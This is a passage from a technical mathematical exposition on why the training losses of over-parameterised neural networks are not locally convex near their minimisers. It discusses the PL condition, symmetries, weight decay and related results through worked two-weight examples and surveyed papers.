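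The two-weight loss $L=\frac12(ab-1)^2$, which is half the toy loss used earlier, is not convex in any neighbourhood of a solution. Its solutions form the curve $ab=1$, which includes $(2,\frac12)$ and $(\frac12,2)$. At their midpoint, $(1.25,1.25)$, $ab=1.5625$ and the loss is about 0.158, although it is zero at both ends. The loss is also positive at the midpoint of solutions that are closer together. The midpoint of $(a,1/a)$ and $(c,1/c)$ has the product $(a+c)^2/(4ac)$, which exceeds 1 whenever $a\neq c$ and both have the same sign. Every ball around a solution contains two such points.

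A loss can be non-convex around its minima even in a region with no bad stationary points. The blog post *Geometry of linearized neural networks* (2016) describes a theorem by Moritz Hardt and Tengyu Ma about networks without activation functions. If every layer is the identity plus a matrix of norm below 1, every stationary point is a global minimiser. For the toy loss, this means writing $a=1+\alpha$ and $b=1+\beta$ with $|\alpha|,|\beta|<1$, which excludes the saddle at the origin. The curve $ab=1$ still runs through the region, so the loss is not convex around any solution there.

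With fewer weights than equations, minimisers are usually isolated points and the Hessian there usually has only positive eigenvalues. Eigenvalues change continuously, so they stay positive in a small ball around the minimiser, and the loss is convex on that ball. Adding the equation $a=1$ to the toy problem makes $(1,1)$ the only solution, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues of about 2.62 and 0.38. Liu and colleagues conclude that local convexity disappears when a model gains enough weights to fit its data.

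### Where the negative curvature comes from

All the negative curvature comes from the second term of the Hessian, in which each prediction error multiplies the curvature of the corresponding output. The errors change sign from one side of a solution to the other, so this term does too. The first term, the Gauss-Newton matrix, has too low a rank to offset negative curvature in every direction.

Here is the argument in full. Choose a direction $v$ with $J(w^*)v=0$, so that moving along $v$ leaves the outputs unchanged to first order, and let $c_i=v^\top\nabla^2F_i(w^*)v$ be the curvature of output $i$ in that direction. Suppose that the $c_i$ are not all zero and that the rows of $J(w^*)$ are linearly independent. Then for any small $\varepsilon>0$ there is a displacement $\delta$, of length proportional to $\varepsilon$, with $J(w^*)\delta=-\varepsilon c$. At $w^*+\delta$, the curvature of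 the loss along $v$ is

$$v^\top\nabla^2L\,v=\underbrace{\lVert J(w^*+\delta)v\rVert^2}_{\text{at most of order }\varepsilon^2}+\sum_i(F_i-y_i)\,v^\top\nabla^2F_i\,v=-\varepsilon\lVert c\rVert^2+\text{smaller terms}$$

This is negative when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and $w^*+\delta$ can be as close to $w^*$ as desired. The vector $c$ is non-zero exactly when the set of solutions bends in the direction $v$, so the Hessian argument relies on the same curvature as the argument about chords.

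Proposition 2 of Liu and colleagues assumes that the Hessian of at least one output has rank above $2n$ at $w^*$, which guarantees a suitable $v$. The condition $J(w^*)v=0$ imposes $n$ linear constraints on $v$, which lower the rank of the Hessian's quadratic form by at most $2n$, so the output still has nonzero curvature along some $v$ that satisfies the condition.

Apart from the condition on the Hessian's rank, the proposition assumes only that $J(w^*)$ is not zero, which is too weak. Consider the two equations $x=0$ and $z_1^2+\dots+z_5^2=0$. At the origin $J$ is not zero, and the second equation has a Hessian of rank 5, which exceeds the threshold of 4. Yet the loss $\frac12x^2+\frac12(z_1^2+\dots+z_5^2)^2$ is convex everywhere. The proof above works if the rows of $J(w^*)$ are linearly independent, or equivalently if the tangent kernel has no zero eigenvalues.

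The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the toy loss the output $ab$ has a Hessian of rank 2, which equals $2n$, so the proposition does not apply. The Hessian of the loss is

$$\nabla^2L=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&2ab-1\\2ab-1&a^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian of the loss $(ab-1)^2/2$ has eigenvalues 0 and $a^2+b^2$ at a solution. At $a=b=\sqrt{1.1}$ they are 2.3 and $-0.1$, so the loss is not convex there. The output $ab$ has a Hessian of rank 2, but rank 2 alone doesn't determine whether the loss is locally convex. The output $a/\sqrt{1-b}$ with target 0 also has a Hessian of rank 2 at the origin, and its loss $a^2/(2(1-b))$ is convex wherever $b<1$. This contradicts an informal remark by Liu and colleagues that rank above 1 is enough to rule out local convexity when there is only one equation.

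These proofs do not establish how strong the negative curvature is. Close to the curve $ab=1$, the lower eigenvalue of the toy loss's Hessian is about $-2(ab-1)/(a^2+b^2)$. For an error $ab-1$ of 0.01 near $(1,1)$, this is about $-0.01$, while the curvature across the curve is about 2. The negative curvature shrinks with the error as a run converges, so a measurement late in training can easily miss it.

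### The eigenvalues at the minimiser itself

Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that with smooth activation functions the solutions typically form a smooth set of dimension $m-n$. At each solution the Hessian has $n$ positive eigenvalues, $m-n$ zeros and no negative ones, which can seem to contradict the claim that the loss is not locally convex there. "Typically" means that if the statement fails for some training labels, an arbitrarily small change to the labels makes it true. The proof uses Sard's theorem to show that, for almost every choice of labels, the rows of $J$ are linearly independent at every solution, which the Hessian argument also assumes.

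The two results are compatible because Cooper counts eigenvalues at the minimiser itself, where none can be negative, while Liu and colleagues describe the points around it. Wherever the network interpolates, the Hessian has at least $m-n$ zero eigenvalues. Cooper's theorem adds that there are typically no more, so every zero eigenvalue belongs to a direction along the solution set. A network with a million weights and 50,000 training values has 950,000 such directions.

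The set could also be empty, in which case the theorem has no content. Cooper rules this out for fully connected networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, if the activation function is zero for negative inputs and rises smoothly for positive ones.

### Adding a single neuron

Convexity can fail even where the solution set is straight. Changing the target of the toy loss from 1 to 0 gives $\frac12a^2b^2$, whose solutions are the two axes, so near $(1,0)$ they form a straight segment. The determinant of the Hessian is $-3a^2b^2$, which is negative everywhere off the axes, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there. Convexity fails near $(1,0)$ because the loss rises more steeply away from the $a$-axis as $a$ increases.

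Small ReLU networks behave similarly, though the picture is more complicated. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) studies a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher". Each network sums the outputs of its ReLU neurons, and the teacher's $k$ neurons have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. The loss is the squared error averaged over a Gaussian input distribution rather than a finite training set. Here, a student is over-parameterised if it has more neurons than the teacher, rather than more weights than training values.

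If student and teacher have the same number of neurons, the global minimisers are isolated. At each of them every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least $\frac14-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.09$, so the loss is strongly convex nearby. If the student has at least one extra neuron, two student neurons can share a teacher neuron $v$ by taking the weights $\alpha v$ and $(1-\alpha)v$, and as $\alpha$ varies the minimisers form a straight segment. Safran and colleagues prove that in this case, if no student neuron is zero at a global minimiser, every neighbourhood of that minimiser contains a point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

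The PL condition fails there too. If two student neurons at $\frac12v$ move apart to $\frac12v+\varepsilon u$ and $\frac12v-\varepsilon u$, with $u$ perpendicular to $v$, their sum is still $v$. The output is therefore correct for every input on which both are active or both are inactive. Exactly one is active on a fraction of inputs proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the error there is also proportional to $\varepsilon$. The average squared error is then of order $\varepsilon^3$, while the squared gradient norm is of order $\varepsilon^4$, so no positive $\mu$ can satisfy the PL inequality as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

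Safran and colleagues show that the loss curves upwards from the minimiser in most directions. The exceptions are displacements that cancel among neurons sharing a teacher neuron. They also prove that gradient descent with small random perturbations gets past these exceptions, but the proof assumes a curvature bound that they could only conjecture and check numerically for this network.

Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, avoid the PL condition in a similar model whose neurons compute absolute values instead of ReLU. Once the loss is below a threshold, its gradient satisfies $\lVert\nabla L\rVert\ge\kappa L$ for a constant $\kappa$ that depends on the teacher but not on the number of student neurons. For a small loss this is weaker than PL, which bounds the gradient norm from below by a multiple of $\sqrt{L}$. A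 descent step then reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $L^2$ instead of $L$, so reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps. Convex theory gives the same form of rate without strong convexity, although the loss here is not convex.

Losing local convexity does not make these networks harder to train. For equal widths from 6 to 100, Safran and colleagues ran gradient descent 500 times from standard random starting weights. At every point where it stopped, including the poor ones, all eigenvalues of the Hessian were positive. The loss can therefore be convex around a poor minimum, which makes the minimum harder to escape. They also prove that replacing one well-chosen neuron with two that share its direction turns such a minimum into a saddle point, provided the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most $k$. All the minima in their experiment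 met that condition.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, worked out how far this escape route extends. They sort the bad minima by the number of student neurons that point away from the teacher neurons while the other neurons adjust to compensate. For a teacher with 17 neurons, they followed training from 10,000 random starts for each student width:

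| Neurons pointing the wrong way | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The remaining runs did not reach a global minimum. One extra neuron removes the simplest kind of bad minimum, but more complicated kinds survive. Huang and colleagues find that some of these cannot be built by adding an idle neuron to a smaller network's minimum, so the theorem about splitting neurons does not cover them. In another comparison in the same paper, gradient descent reached the global minimum in 64% of runs with 18 neurons and 78% with 19. The exact shares are therefore less certain than the trend, but in both comparisons the success rate rises as the minimisers lose their convex neighbourhoods.

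### What takes the place of convexity

For most over-parameterised models the PL condition can do the work of convexity, and it comes from first derivatives alone. Write $r=F(w)-y$ for the vector of errors, so that the gradient of the squared loss is $J^\top r$, and let $K=JJ^\top$ be the tangent kernel at the current weights. Then

$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2=\tfrac12\,r^\top K\,r\ \ge\ \lambda_{\min}(K)\cdot\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2=\lambda_{\min}(K)\,L$$

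Liu and colleagues conclude that the PL condition holds with constant $\mu$ on any region where the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel stays above $\mu$. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved a PL-type inequality near random initialisation.

In the toy loss the kernel is the single number $a^2+b^2$, so the inequality is an equality with $\mu=a^2+b^2$, which is zero only at the origin. Liu and colleagues expect the same pattern in general, with degenerate kernels occurring only on a set whose dimension is $m-n+1$ lower than that of the whole space. For two weights and one equation, that set is a point. The difference in dimension grows with the surplus of weights. This argument only counts dimensions for a typical system, so it gives no bound on $\mu$ near the degenerate set.

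The bad set can still matter. From $(1,-1)$, gradient descent with small steps moves along the line $a=-b$ and converges to the origin, where the loss is $\frac12$. For very small steps, $a^2-b^2$ stays constant during training, so a run from $(2,0)$ always has $a^2+b^2\ge4$ and stays away from the origin.

As in the proof for very wide networks, convergence requires only that the path of training stays where the condition holds. Suppose the loss has shrunk by a factor of at least $1-\eta\mu$ at every step so far, and let $\Lambda$ be an upper bound on the norm of $J$. The error vector after $t$ steps is then at most $(1-\eta\mu)^{t/2}\lVert r_0\rVert$ long, and the next step is at most $\eta\Lambda$ times that. Adding up the steps as a geometric series gives

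$$\sum_t\lVert w_{t+1}-w_t\rVert\ \le\ \frac{\eta\Lambda\lVert r_0\rVert}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}}\ \le\ \frac{2\Lambda\lVert r_0\rVert}{\mu}$$

If the PL condition holds on a ball of this radius around the initial weights, gradient descent never leaves the ball. The loss falls exponentially to zero, and the weights converge to a solution inside the ball. The theorem therefore proves both that a solution exists and that gradient descent finds it. The learning rate must be at most $1/(\Lambda^2+\beta\lVert r_0\rVert)$, where $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the outputs. Liu and colleagues also prove a version for SGD, which holds with probability $1-p$ if the PL condition is satisfied on a larger ball, whose radius is proportional to $1/p$.

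They apply this to wide networks with smooth activations. A width of order $nR^{6D+2}$, for $D$ hidden layers, is enough for the PL condition to hold on a ball of radius $R$ around the random initialisation. The result also covers networks with a non-linear output layer, whose tangent kernel changes during training even when the network is very wide. A nearly constant kernel is therefore sufficient but not necessary for exponential convergence.

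What does the PL condition imply about the shape of the surface? Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, answered this for losses that are twice continuously differentiable. Near a minimiser, four properties turn out to be equivalent, up to a slightly smaller constant and neighbourhood:

- the PL condition;
- the error bound, by which the gradient is at least $\mu$ times the distance to the nearest minimiser;
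- quadratic growth, by which the excess loss is at least $\frac{\mu}{2}$ times the square of that distance;
- the Morse-Bott property, by which the minimisers form a smooth surface and the Hessian has curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction perpendicular to it.

So if the PL condition holds near a minimiser, the loss there forms a valley that is flat along its floor and strongly convex across it. If the floor bends, the loss is not convex on any neighbourhood of the minimiser, but it is still strongly convex on a slice straight across the valley. The same paper also shows that regression problems have this form whenever a solution exists and the rank of $J$ is constant near the solutions. The equivalence explains the failure in the student-teacher network, where the loss is twice continuously differentiable as long as no neuron is zero. A loss that grows like $\varepsilon^3$ violates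 quadratic growth, so the other three properties must fail as well.

The equivalence can fail when a function has no continuous second derivative. Rebjock and Boumal give an example that has a continuous gradient and satisfies the PL condition, but whose minimisers form a cross, which is not a smooth surface.

*Nesterov acceleration in benignly non-convex landscapes* (2024) tests numerically for local convexity in a network trained on a small data set. It uses the gradient in place of the direction to the nearest minimiser, which is unknown, and finds that the loss is strongly convex along the gradient very close to the minimisers. Strong convexity in that one direction is about as close as an over-parameterised network comes to local convexity. The paper also proves that the loss as a whole cannot be convex if its minimisers form a closed, bounded surface, because such a surface cannot be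 straight everywhere.

### Models that cannot fit all their data

The largest language models may have no more weights than equations. For these models, the contrast drawn by Liu and colleagues would at face value restore local convexity, because minimisers should be isolated. The derivation of the PL condition above would also fail, because with more equations than weights the $n\times n$ tangent kernel cannot have full rank, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero everywhere.

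Liu and colleagues suggest a way to keep most of the theory. They require the PL inequality only where the loss exceeds some $\varepsilon$, and gradient descent then reaches a loss of $\varepsilon$ at a linear rate, whatever the surface looks like below that level. They conjecture, but do not test, that large models trained on large data sets stay in such a region until training stops. Their inequality compares the gradient with the whole loss rather than with its excess over the minimum. If the lowest achievable loss is well above zero, the gradient vanishes at the minimiser while the loss does not, so $\varepsilon$ must lie clearly above the minimum and the result cannot cover the part of a run that comes closest to it.

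Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, criticise the PL approach because proving that a deep network satisfies the condition takes a lot of over-parameterisation, often more than is practical. They propose a different condition that allows saddle points and still guarantees that gradient methods converge.

The return of local convexity is doubtful in any case, because the argument assumes that minimisers are isolated, and symmetries of the network prevent this. Multiplying the weights entering a ReLU neuron by any $\lambda>0$ and dividing the weights leaving it by $\lambda$ does not change the function the network computes. Every minimiser therefore lies on a curve of equally good weights, however many training examples there are.

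The toy loss shows that the non-convexity comes back with the symmetry. Fit the model $f(x)=ab\,x$ to a thousand noisy data points with the squared loss. There are two weights and a thousand equations, and no exact solution. The average loss is

$$\tfrac12s(ab-p)^2+\text{constant}$$

where $s$ is the mean of $x^2$ and $p$ is the slope of the best-fitting line. Apart from the constant, the scale and the target, this is the loss from before. It has a curve of minimisers with no convex neighbourhood around any of them (if $p$ is zero, the minimisers are the two axes, which makes no difference).

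The same reasoning works for a real ReLU network. Take a neuron in the last hidden layer, with incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weights $v$, at a minimiser of the loss. For any positive $\lambda\neq1$, the points $(\lambda u,v/\lambda)$ and $(u/\lambda,\lambda v)$ have the same loss as the minimiser. Their midpoint multiplies both $u$ and $v$ by $q=\frac12(\lambda+1/\lambda)>1$, and so multiplies the neuron's contribution to the output by $q^2$. With the squared loss, the training loss is quadratic in the factor that scales this contribution, with its minimum at 1. If the neuron contributes to the output on at least one training example, the loss is therefore strictly higher at the midpoint than at the two ends. Since $\lambda$ can be as close to 1 as desired, the loss is not convex on any ball around the minimiser. The argument does not depend on the number of training examples.

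Transformers, the networks behind language models, also have rotational symmetries. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector through their inner product, so rotating both in the same way leaves the comparison unchanged. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) notes that the weights for the head's values and outputs have the same symmetry. In a head of dimension $d$, each of the two rotation groups has $d(d-1)/2$ independent directions, for a total of 4,032 per head when $d=64$. At the midpoint between two opposite rotations by a small angle, part of the product is again smaller, so the loss there is generally different.

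Some design choices remove part of this freedom. Many language models encode word positions by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the position, and only rotations compatible with all of these survive. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026), a more speculative paper, counts $d/2$ remaining directions for queries and keys, which lowers the total for $d=64$ to 2,048. The weights of the feed-forward blocks also have a rotation symmetry. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes it as more restricted in networks with skip connections, where the rotation has to act on neighbouring blocks together. Weight decay fixes the scale of each neuron's weights but cannot remove rotations, because they do not change the size of the weights.

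According to *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026), each continuous symmetry produces zeros in the Hessian at every stationary point, because the loss has no curvature along the directions in which the symmetry moves the weights. A transformer's loss has such symmetries, so it cannot be strongly convex around a minimiser unless the symmetries leave that minimiser unchanged. Fully connected networks with activations such as tanh have no rescaling symmetry, so the classical picture of isolated, locally convex minima could hold for them when there are more data points than weights.

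This kind of non-convexity arguably matters less than it seems, because it can depend on the choice of coordinates. In the toy example it vanishes if the loss is written as a function of the product $p=ab$, which gives $\frac12(p-1)^2$. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) computes curvature for small networks in coordinates that treat equivalent weights as one point. Rescaling the weights without changing the network's predictions changes the ordinary Hessian's eigenvalues, especially the small ones, but leaves the eigenvalues in the new coordinates the same.

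Gradient descent still runs in the original coordinates, so the step limits and rates of convex theory do not carry over automatically. But Rebjock and Boumal show that if the Hessian is positive definite at a minimum in the symmetry-free coordinates, the loss has the Morse-Bott property at the corresponding minimisers in the original coordinates. The PL condition then holds nearby, with the loss measured relative to its value at the minimum instead of zero, and gradient descent that settles there converges at a linear rate. Whether the minima of large language models have a positive definite Hessian in the symmetry-free coordinates is an empirical question, and it may not matter for training runs that stop long before reaching a minimum.

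## Conditions under which convexity can be proved

Proofs that the loss is not locally convex rely on a continuum of equally good weights around each minimiser. Where no such continuum exists, the loss can be locally convex, and this has been proved for networks without spare neurons and for some losses with weight decay. Other results show that training is convex in different variables, but the loss remains non-convex in the weights.

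### Networks without spare neurons

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, study a student network with exactly as many neurons as the teacher that produced the labels. The inputs are vectors of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and the labels contain no noise:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i^*\,\phi(\langle w_i^*,x\rangle)$$

The teacher has at most as many neurons as the input has dimensions ($k\le d$). The student starts with the correct output weights $v_i^*$ and trains only its hidden weights.

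The activation function $\phi$ must be non-decreasing and either smooth or piecewise linear, and $\rho$, which measures how far $\phi$ is from linear, must be positive. For ReLU, $\rho=\frac14-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.091$, which is also the lower bound on the eigenvalues in the equal-width case of Safran and colleagues. For a linear activation, $\rho=0$ and strong convexity fails, because the output depends only on $\sum_i v_i^*w_i$, and many different sets of weights give the same sum.

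Let $W^*$ be the matrix with columns $w_i^*$ and singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_k$. Write $\kappa=\sigma_1/\sigma_k$ and $q=\prod_i(\sigma_i/\sigma_k)$. For ReLU and output weights of $\pm1$, the theorem applies to any fixed $W$ with

$$\lVert W-W^*\rVert\ \le\ c\,\frac{\rho^2}{k^2\kappa^5q^2}\,\lVert W^*\rVert$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. With high probability, every eigenvalue of the Hessian at $W$ is then at least of order $\rho/(\kappa^2q)$. The number of samples must be at least $d$ times a polynomial in the other quantities and in $\log d$.

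This region is small. For ten perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, $\kappa=q=1$ and the relative radius is about $0.00008\,c$. For twenty neurons, if half of the singular values are twice as large as the others, $q$ is 1,024 and the factor $\kappa^5q^2$ divides the radius by a further 34 million. The constants in the proof were not chosen to be tight, so the true region may be much larger. If two teacher neurons point in the same direction, $\sigma_k$ is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

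The theorem also requires $W$ to be chosen independently of the samples, but gradient descent computes each new $W$ from them. Zhong and colleagues therefore use fresh samples at every gradient step in their convergence proof, which covers only smooth activations. With ReLU, the bound does not cover the kinks, where the loss can bend downwards even when the Hessian on either side has only positive eigenvalues.

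To get into the region, they estimate the teacher's weights from averages that combine the labels with products of input coordinates. In an experiment with ten input dimensions, five neurons and 10,000 samples, gradient descent converged fastest from this estimate. It also converged from random hidden weights if the output weights started at their correct values, but not when both layers started at random. These runs reused the same samples at every step, so the need for fresh samples is probably a limitation of the proof.

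Fu, Chi and Liang (2018), in *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy*, remove that limitation for a classification problem. Their network averages $K$ sigmoid neurons, and its output is the probability that the label is 1. With high probability the cross-entropy loss on a single set of samples is strongly convex on the whole ball of radius

$$r=\frac{c}{\sqrt K}\cdot\frac{\rho}{\kappa^2q}$$

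around $W^*$, with a slightly different definition of $\rho$. This is local convexity in the strict sense. Because the labels are random, $W^*$ itself is not a minimiser of the training loss. The ball contains exactly one minimiser, whose distance from $W^*$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ as the number of samples $n$ grows, and gradient descent started in the ball converges to it at a linear rate.

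The proof requires a number of samples that grows like $dK^5\log^2d$. For ten neurons this is at least of order $100{,}000\,d$, while the network has only $10\,d$ weights, which is the opposite of over-parameterisation. The loss is also not convex beyond the ball, because every reordering of the neurons gives another equally good set of weights. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings, each with its own convex ball.

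### Weight decay on the two-weight loss

Weight decay can remove a continuum of minimisers even when the network has more weights than it needs. Take the two-weight loss with a penalty:

$$L_\lambda(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2),\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

Without the penalty the minimisers form the curve $ab=1$, and none of them has a convex neighbourhood. Among weights with the same positive product, the penalty is smallest when $a=b$, so only the two points $a=b=\pm\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ remain. The Hessian is

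$$\nabla^2L_\lambda=\begin{pmatrix}b^2+\lambda&2ab-1\\2ab-1&a^2+\lambda\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues at the minimisers are $2-2\lambda$ and $2\lambda$. Both are positive, so the loss is strongly convex on some ball around each minimiser.

The ball is small. Along the line $a=b$, the Hessian's eigenvalues are $3a^2+\lambda-1$ and $1+\lambda-a^2$. For $\lambda=0.1$, both are non-negative when $a^2$ is between 0.3 and 1.1, and the minimiser is at $a^2=0.9$. Increasing both weights from 0.949 to 1.049 therefore reaches the edge of the convex region. In general, the edge is about $\lambda$ away in each weight, so for $\lambda=0.0005$, increasing both weights by about 0.0005 reaches it. For this $\lambda$, the condition number at the minimiser is 1,999, and the bound for gradient descent on a convex loss guarantees a thousandfold reduction of the error within about 14,000 steps.

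This local convexity also depends on $a$ and $b$ being single numbers. In a linear network with several hidden neurons, they are vectors with two or more entries, and $\langle a,b\rangle$ replaces $ab$. The minimisers are then all the pairs $a=b$ with $\lVert a\rVert^2=1-\lambda$, which form a circle or a sphere because rotating $a$ and $b$ together changes neither the output nor the penalty. The midpoint of two neighbouring minimisers lies inside the circle or sphere and has a higher loss, so the loss is again not convex around any minimiser.

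### Piecewise strong convexity

ReLU networks do not have this rotational symmetry in their hidden layers, so weight decay might work better for them. Milne (2018) tests this idea in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks* for networks with $H$ hidden layers, one output and the squared loss. As long as no neuron switches on or off for any training example, the output is a polynomial in the weights, so the weight space splits into pieces on which the loss is smooth.

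On each piece Milne bounds the negative curvature. Let $\ell$ be the training loss without the penalty, $r$ the length of the longest input and $\lVert W\rVert_*$ the largest spectral norm of any layer. In every direction the curvature of $\ell$ is at least $-\sqrt2\,H(H+1)\,r\,\lVert W\rVert_*^{H-1}\sqrt{\ell(W)}$. Weight decay adds $\lambda$ to the curvature, so the total is positive wherever

$$\sqrt{\ell(W)}\;\lVert W\rVert_*^{H-1}\ <\ \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt2\,H(H+1)\,r}$$

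The region contains every set of weights with zero training error, but it can be very thin around these points. With ten hidden layers, inputs of length 1, $\lVert W\rVert_*=1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, weights are in the region only if the training loss is below about $10^{-11}$.

Strong convexity on each piece also does not make the whole function convex. For example, $(|w|-1)^2$ has curvature 2 on both sides of zero but a peak at zero and two separate minima. Milne does show that minima in the region are isolated. At a point where the gradient exists and is zero, every piece that meets there curves upwards, so the loss rises in all directions and no other minimum can be arbitrarily close.

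The trouble is that the region contains only one minimum of the penalised loss, the point where all weights are zero. Suppose there were another. Multiplying one layer by a positive factor leaves every neuron's on-or-off state unchanged and multiplies the outputs by the same factor. At a minimum the loss has zero slope along this rescaling. With $y_i$ for the output on example $i$ and $e_i$ for its error, this means

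$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_iy_i=-\lambda\lVert W_j\rVert^2\quad\text{for every layer }j$$

where $\lVert W_j\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $j$. Now rescale all $H+1$ layers together. The second derivative of each output is $H(H+1)y_i$, and the squared length of the direction is $(H+1)\lVert W_j\rVert^2$. The part of the curvature that comes from the errors is therefore exactly $-H\lambda$ per unit of squared length. In Milne's region this part must be greater than $-\lambda$, which is impossible for $H\ge1$.

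Milne proves the same conclusion for linear networks, where it follows from rotations. The two-weight loss shows that the obstacle lies in the method. Its non-zero minimisers have convex neighbourhoods because of the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, which Milne's bound leaves out. They lie outside the region, which requires $\sqrt\ell<0.35\lambda$, because they have $\sqrt\ell=0.71\lambda$.

Milne also shows that the region contains all global minimisers if $\lambda$ is large enough. By the argument above, this can only happen when the best network outputs zero everywhere. The paper's small regression experiment is such a case. It fits $x/4$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1 with two hidden neurons and $\lambda=0.4$, and 87% of the decrease in the loss, averaged over 1,000 runs, happens inside the region. But a neuron with input weight $u$ and output weight $\alpha$ can lower the training loss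 by at most $0.25\,|\alpha u|$, while its penalty is at least $0.4\,|\alpha u|$, so all the weights shrink to zero.

The experiments on image classification do not depend on the region. Milne trained networks with cross-entropy and measured the curvature of the loss along its gradient. When this curvature is positive and the steps are very small, the loss is a convex function of training time.

| Data set | Network | Test accuracy | Share of the loss decrease after the curvature became positive for good |
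|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet-5 | 97.3% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22-layer residual network | 84.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22-layer residual network | 54.0% | 100% |

Curvature stayed positive throughout all 20 runs on CIFAR-10 and 19 of the 20 on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that the loss curves upwards along the path of training, but weak evidence that it is convex around the path, because each measurement covers only one of very many directions and the loss may curve downwards in the others.

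### Weight decay with spare neurons

*Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) shows exactly when weight decay leaves isolated minimisers in two-layer ReLU networks, assuming a loss that is strictly convex in the outputs, such as the squared loss. This depends on two critical widths, $m^*\le M^*$, which the training data and the penalty determine.

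There are finitely many global minimisers at width $m^*$. Adding one neuron creates a continuum, because a neuron with input weights $u$ and output weight $\alpha$ can split into two copies, one with both weights scaled by $\sqrt s$ and the other with both scaled by $\sqrt{1-s}$, for any $s$ between 0 and 1. The copies' total output and total penalty equal those of the original neuron. Isolated minimisers may exist alongside the continuum up to width $M^*$, but there are none from width $M^*+1$ onwards. In an example with two data points, the set of minimisers is finite at width 1, contains both isolated and non-isolated minimisers at width 2, and is connected at width 3.

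All the global minimisers produce the same outputs on the training data, so they have the same training error and therefore the same penalty. This places them on a sphere around the origin, which contains no straight segment. The loss cannot be convex on a ball around a minimiser that is not isolated, because the minimisers in the ball would then include a straight segment. So at width $M^*+1$ and above, the weight-decayed loss of a two-layer ReLU network is not convex around any of its global minimisers.

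Weight decay therefore can't be relied on to make over-parameterised training locally convex. It removes the rescaling symmetry, but a single spare neuron can still break local convexity, and wide networks have many spare neurons.

### Strong convexity in some directions

Since the loss is flat along the minimisers, one remedy is to require strong convexity only in directions that matter. *Restricted strong convexity* does this, and *Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations* (2022) applies it to deep networks whose weights stay within a ball around their starting values. For a fixed $w$ and a set $S$ of other weights, the condition is

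$$L(w')\ \ge\ L(w)+\langle\nabla L(w),w'-w\rangle+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w'-w\rVert^2\quad\text{for all }w'\in S$$

with $\alpha>0$. The set $S$ need not be a neighbourhood of $w$, so the condition can hold where the loss is not convex.

Whether convexity can be proved along a direction depends on how that direction changes the network's output. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the output over the training examples, and suppose, as the paper does, that the second derivative of $\ell$ with respect to the output is at least $a>0$. The Gauss-Newton part of the curvature along a unit vector $v$ is then at least $a\langle\bar g,v\rangle^2$, which is positive for every direction that changes the average output. The rest of the Hessian cannot cancel it if the errors or the curvature of the outputs are small enough. The Gauss-Newton part is zero along directions perpendicular to all the output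 gradients, and an over-parameterised network has many of them. The assumption on $a$ holds for the squared loss but fails for cross-entropy with unbounded outputs, because the second derivative goes to zero as the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1.

Restricted strong convexity gives a version of the PL condition. The right-hand side of the inequality is a quadratic in $w'$ whose lowest value is $L(w)-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert^2$, so every $w'$ in $S$ satisfies

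$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert^2\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(L(w)-L(w')\big)$$

The comparison is with the best point in $S$, which may not be a global minimiser. A proof of convergence must therefore also show that $S$ contains points of low enough loss at every step.

### An equivalent convex problem

The two-weight loss is convex as a function of the product $p=ab$, and the penalty does not change this. For a given $p$, the smallest possible penalty $\frac\lambda2(a^2+b^2)$ is $\lambda|p|$, so minimising the penalised loss amounts to minimising

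$$\tfrac12(p-1)^2+\lambda|p|$$

This function is convex everywhere, and its minimum is at $p=1-\lambda$, which agrees with $a=b=\pm\sqrt{1-\lambda}$.

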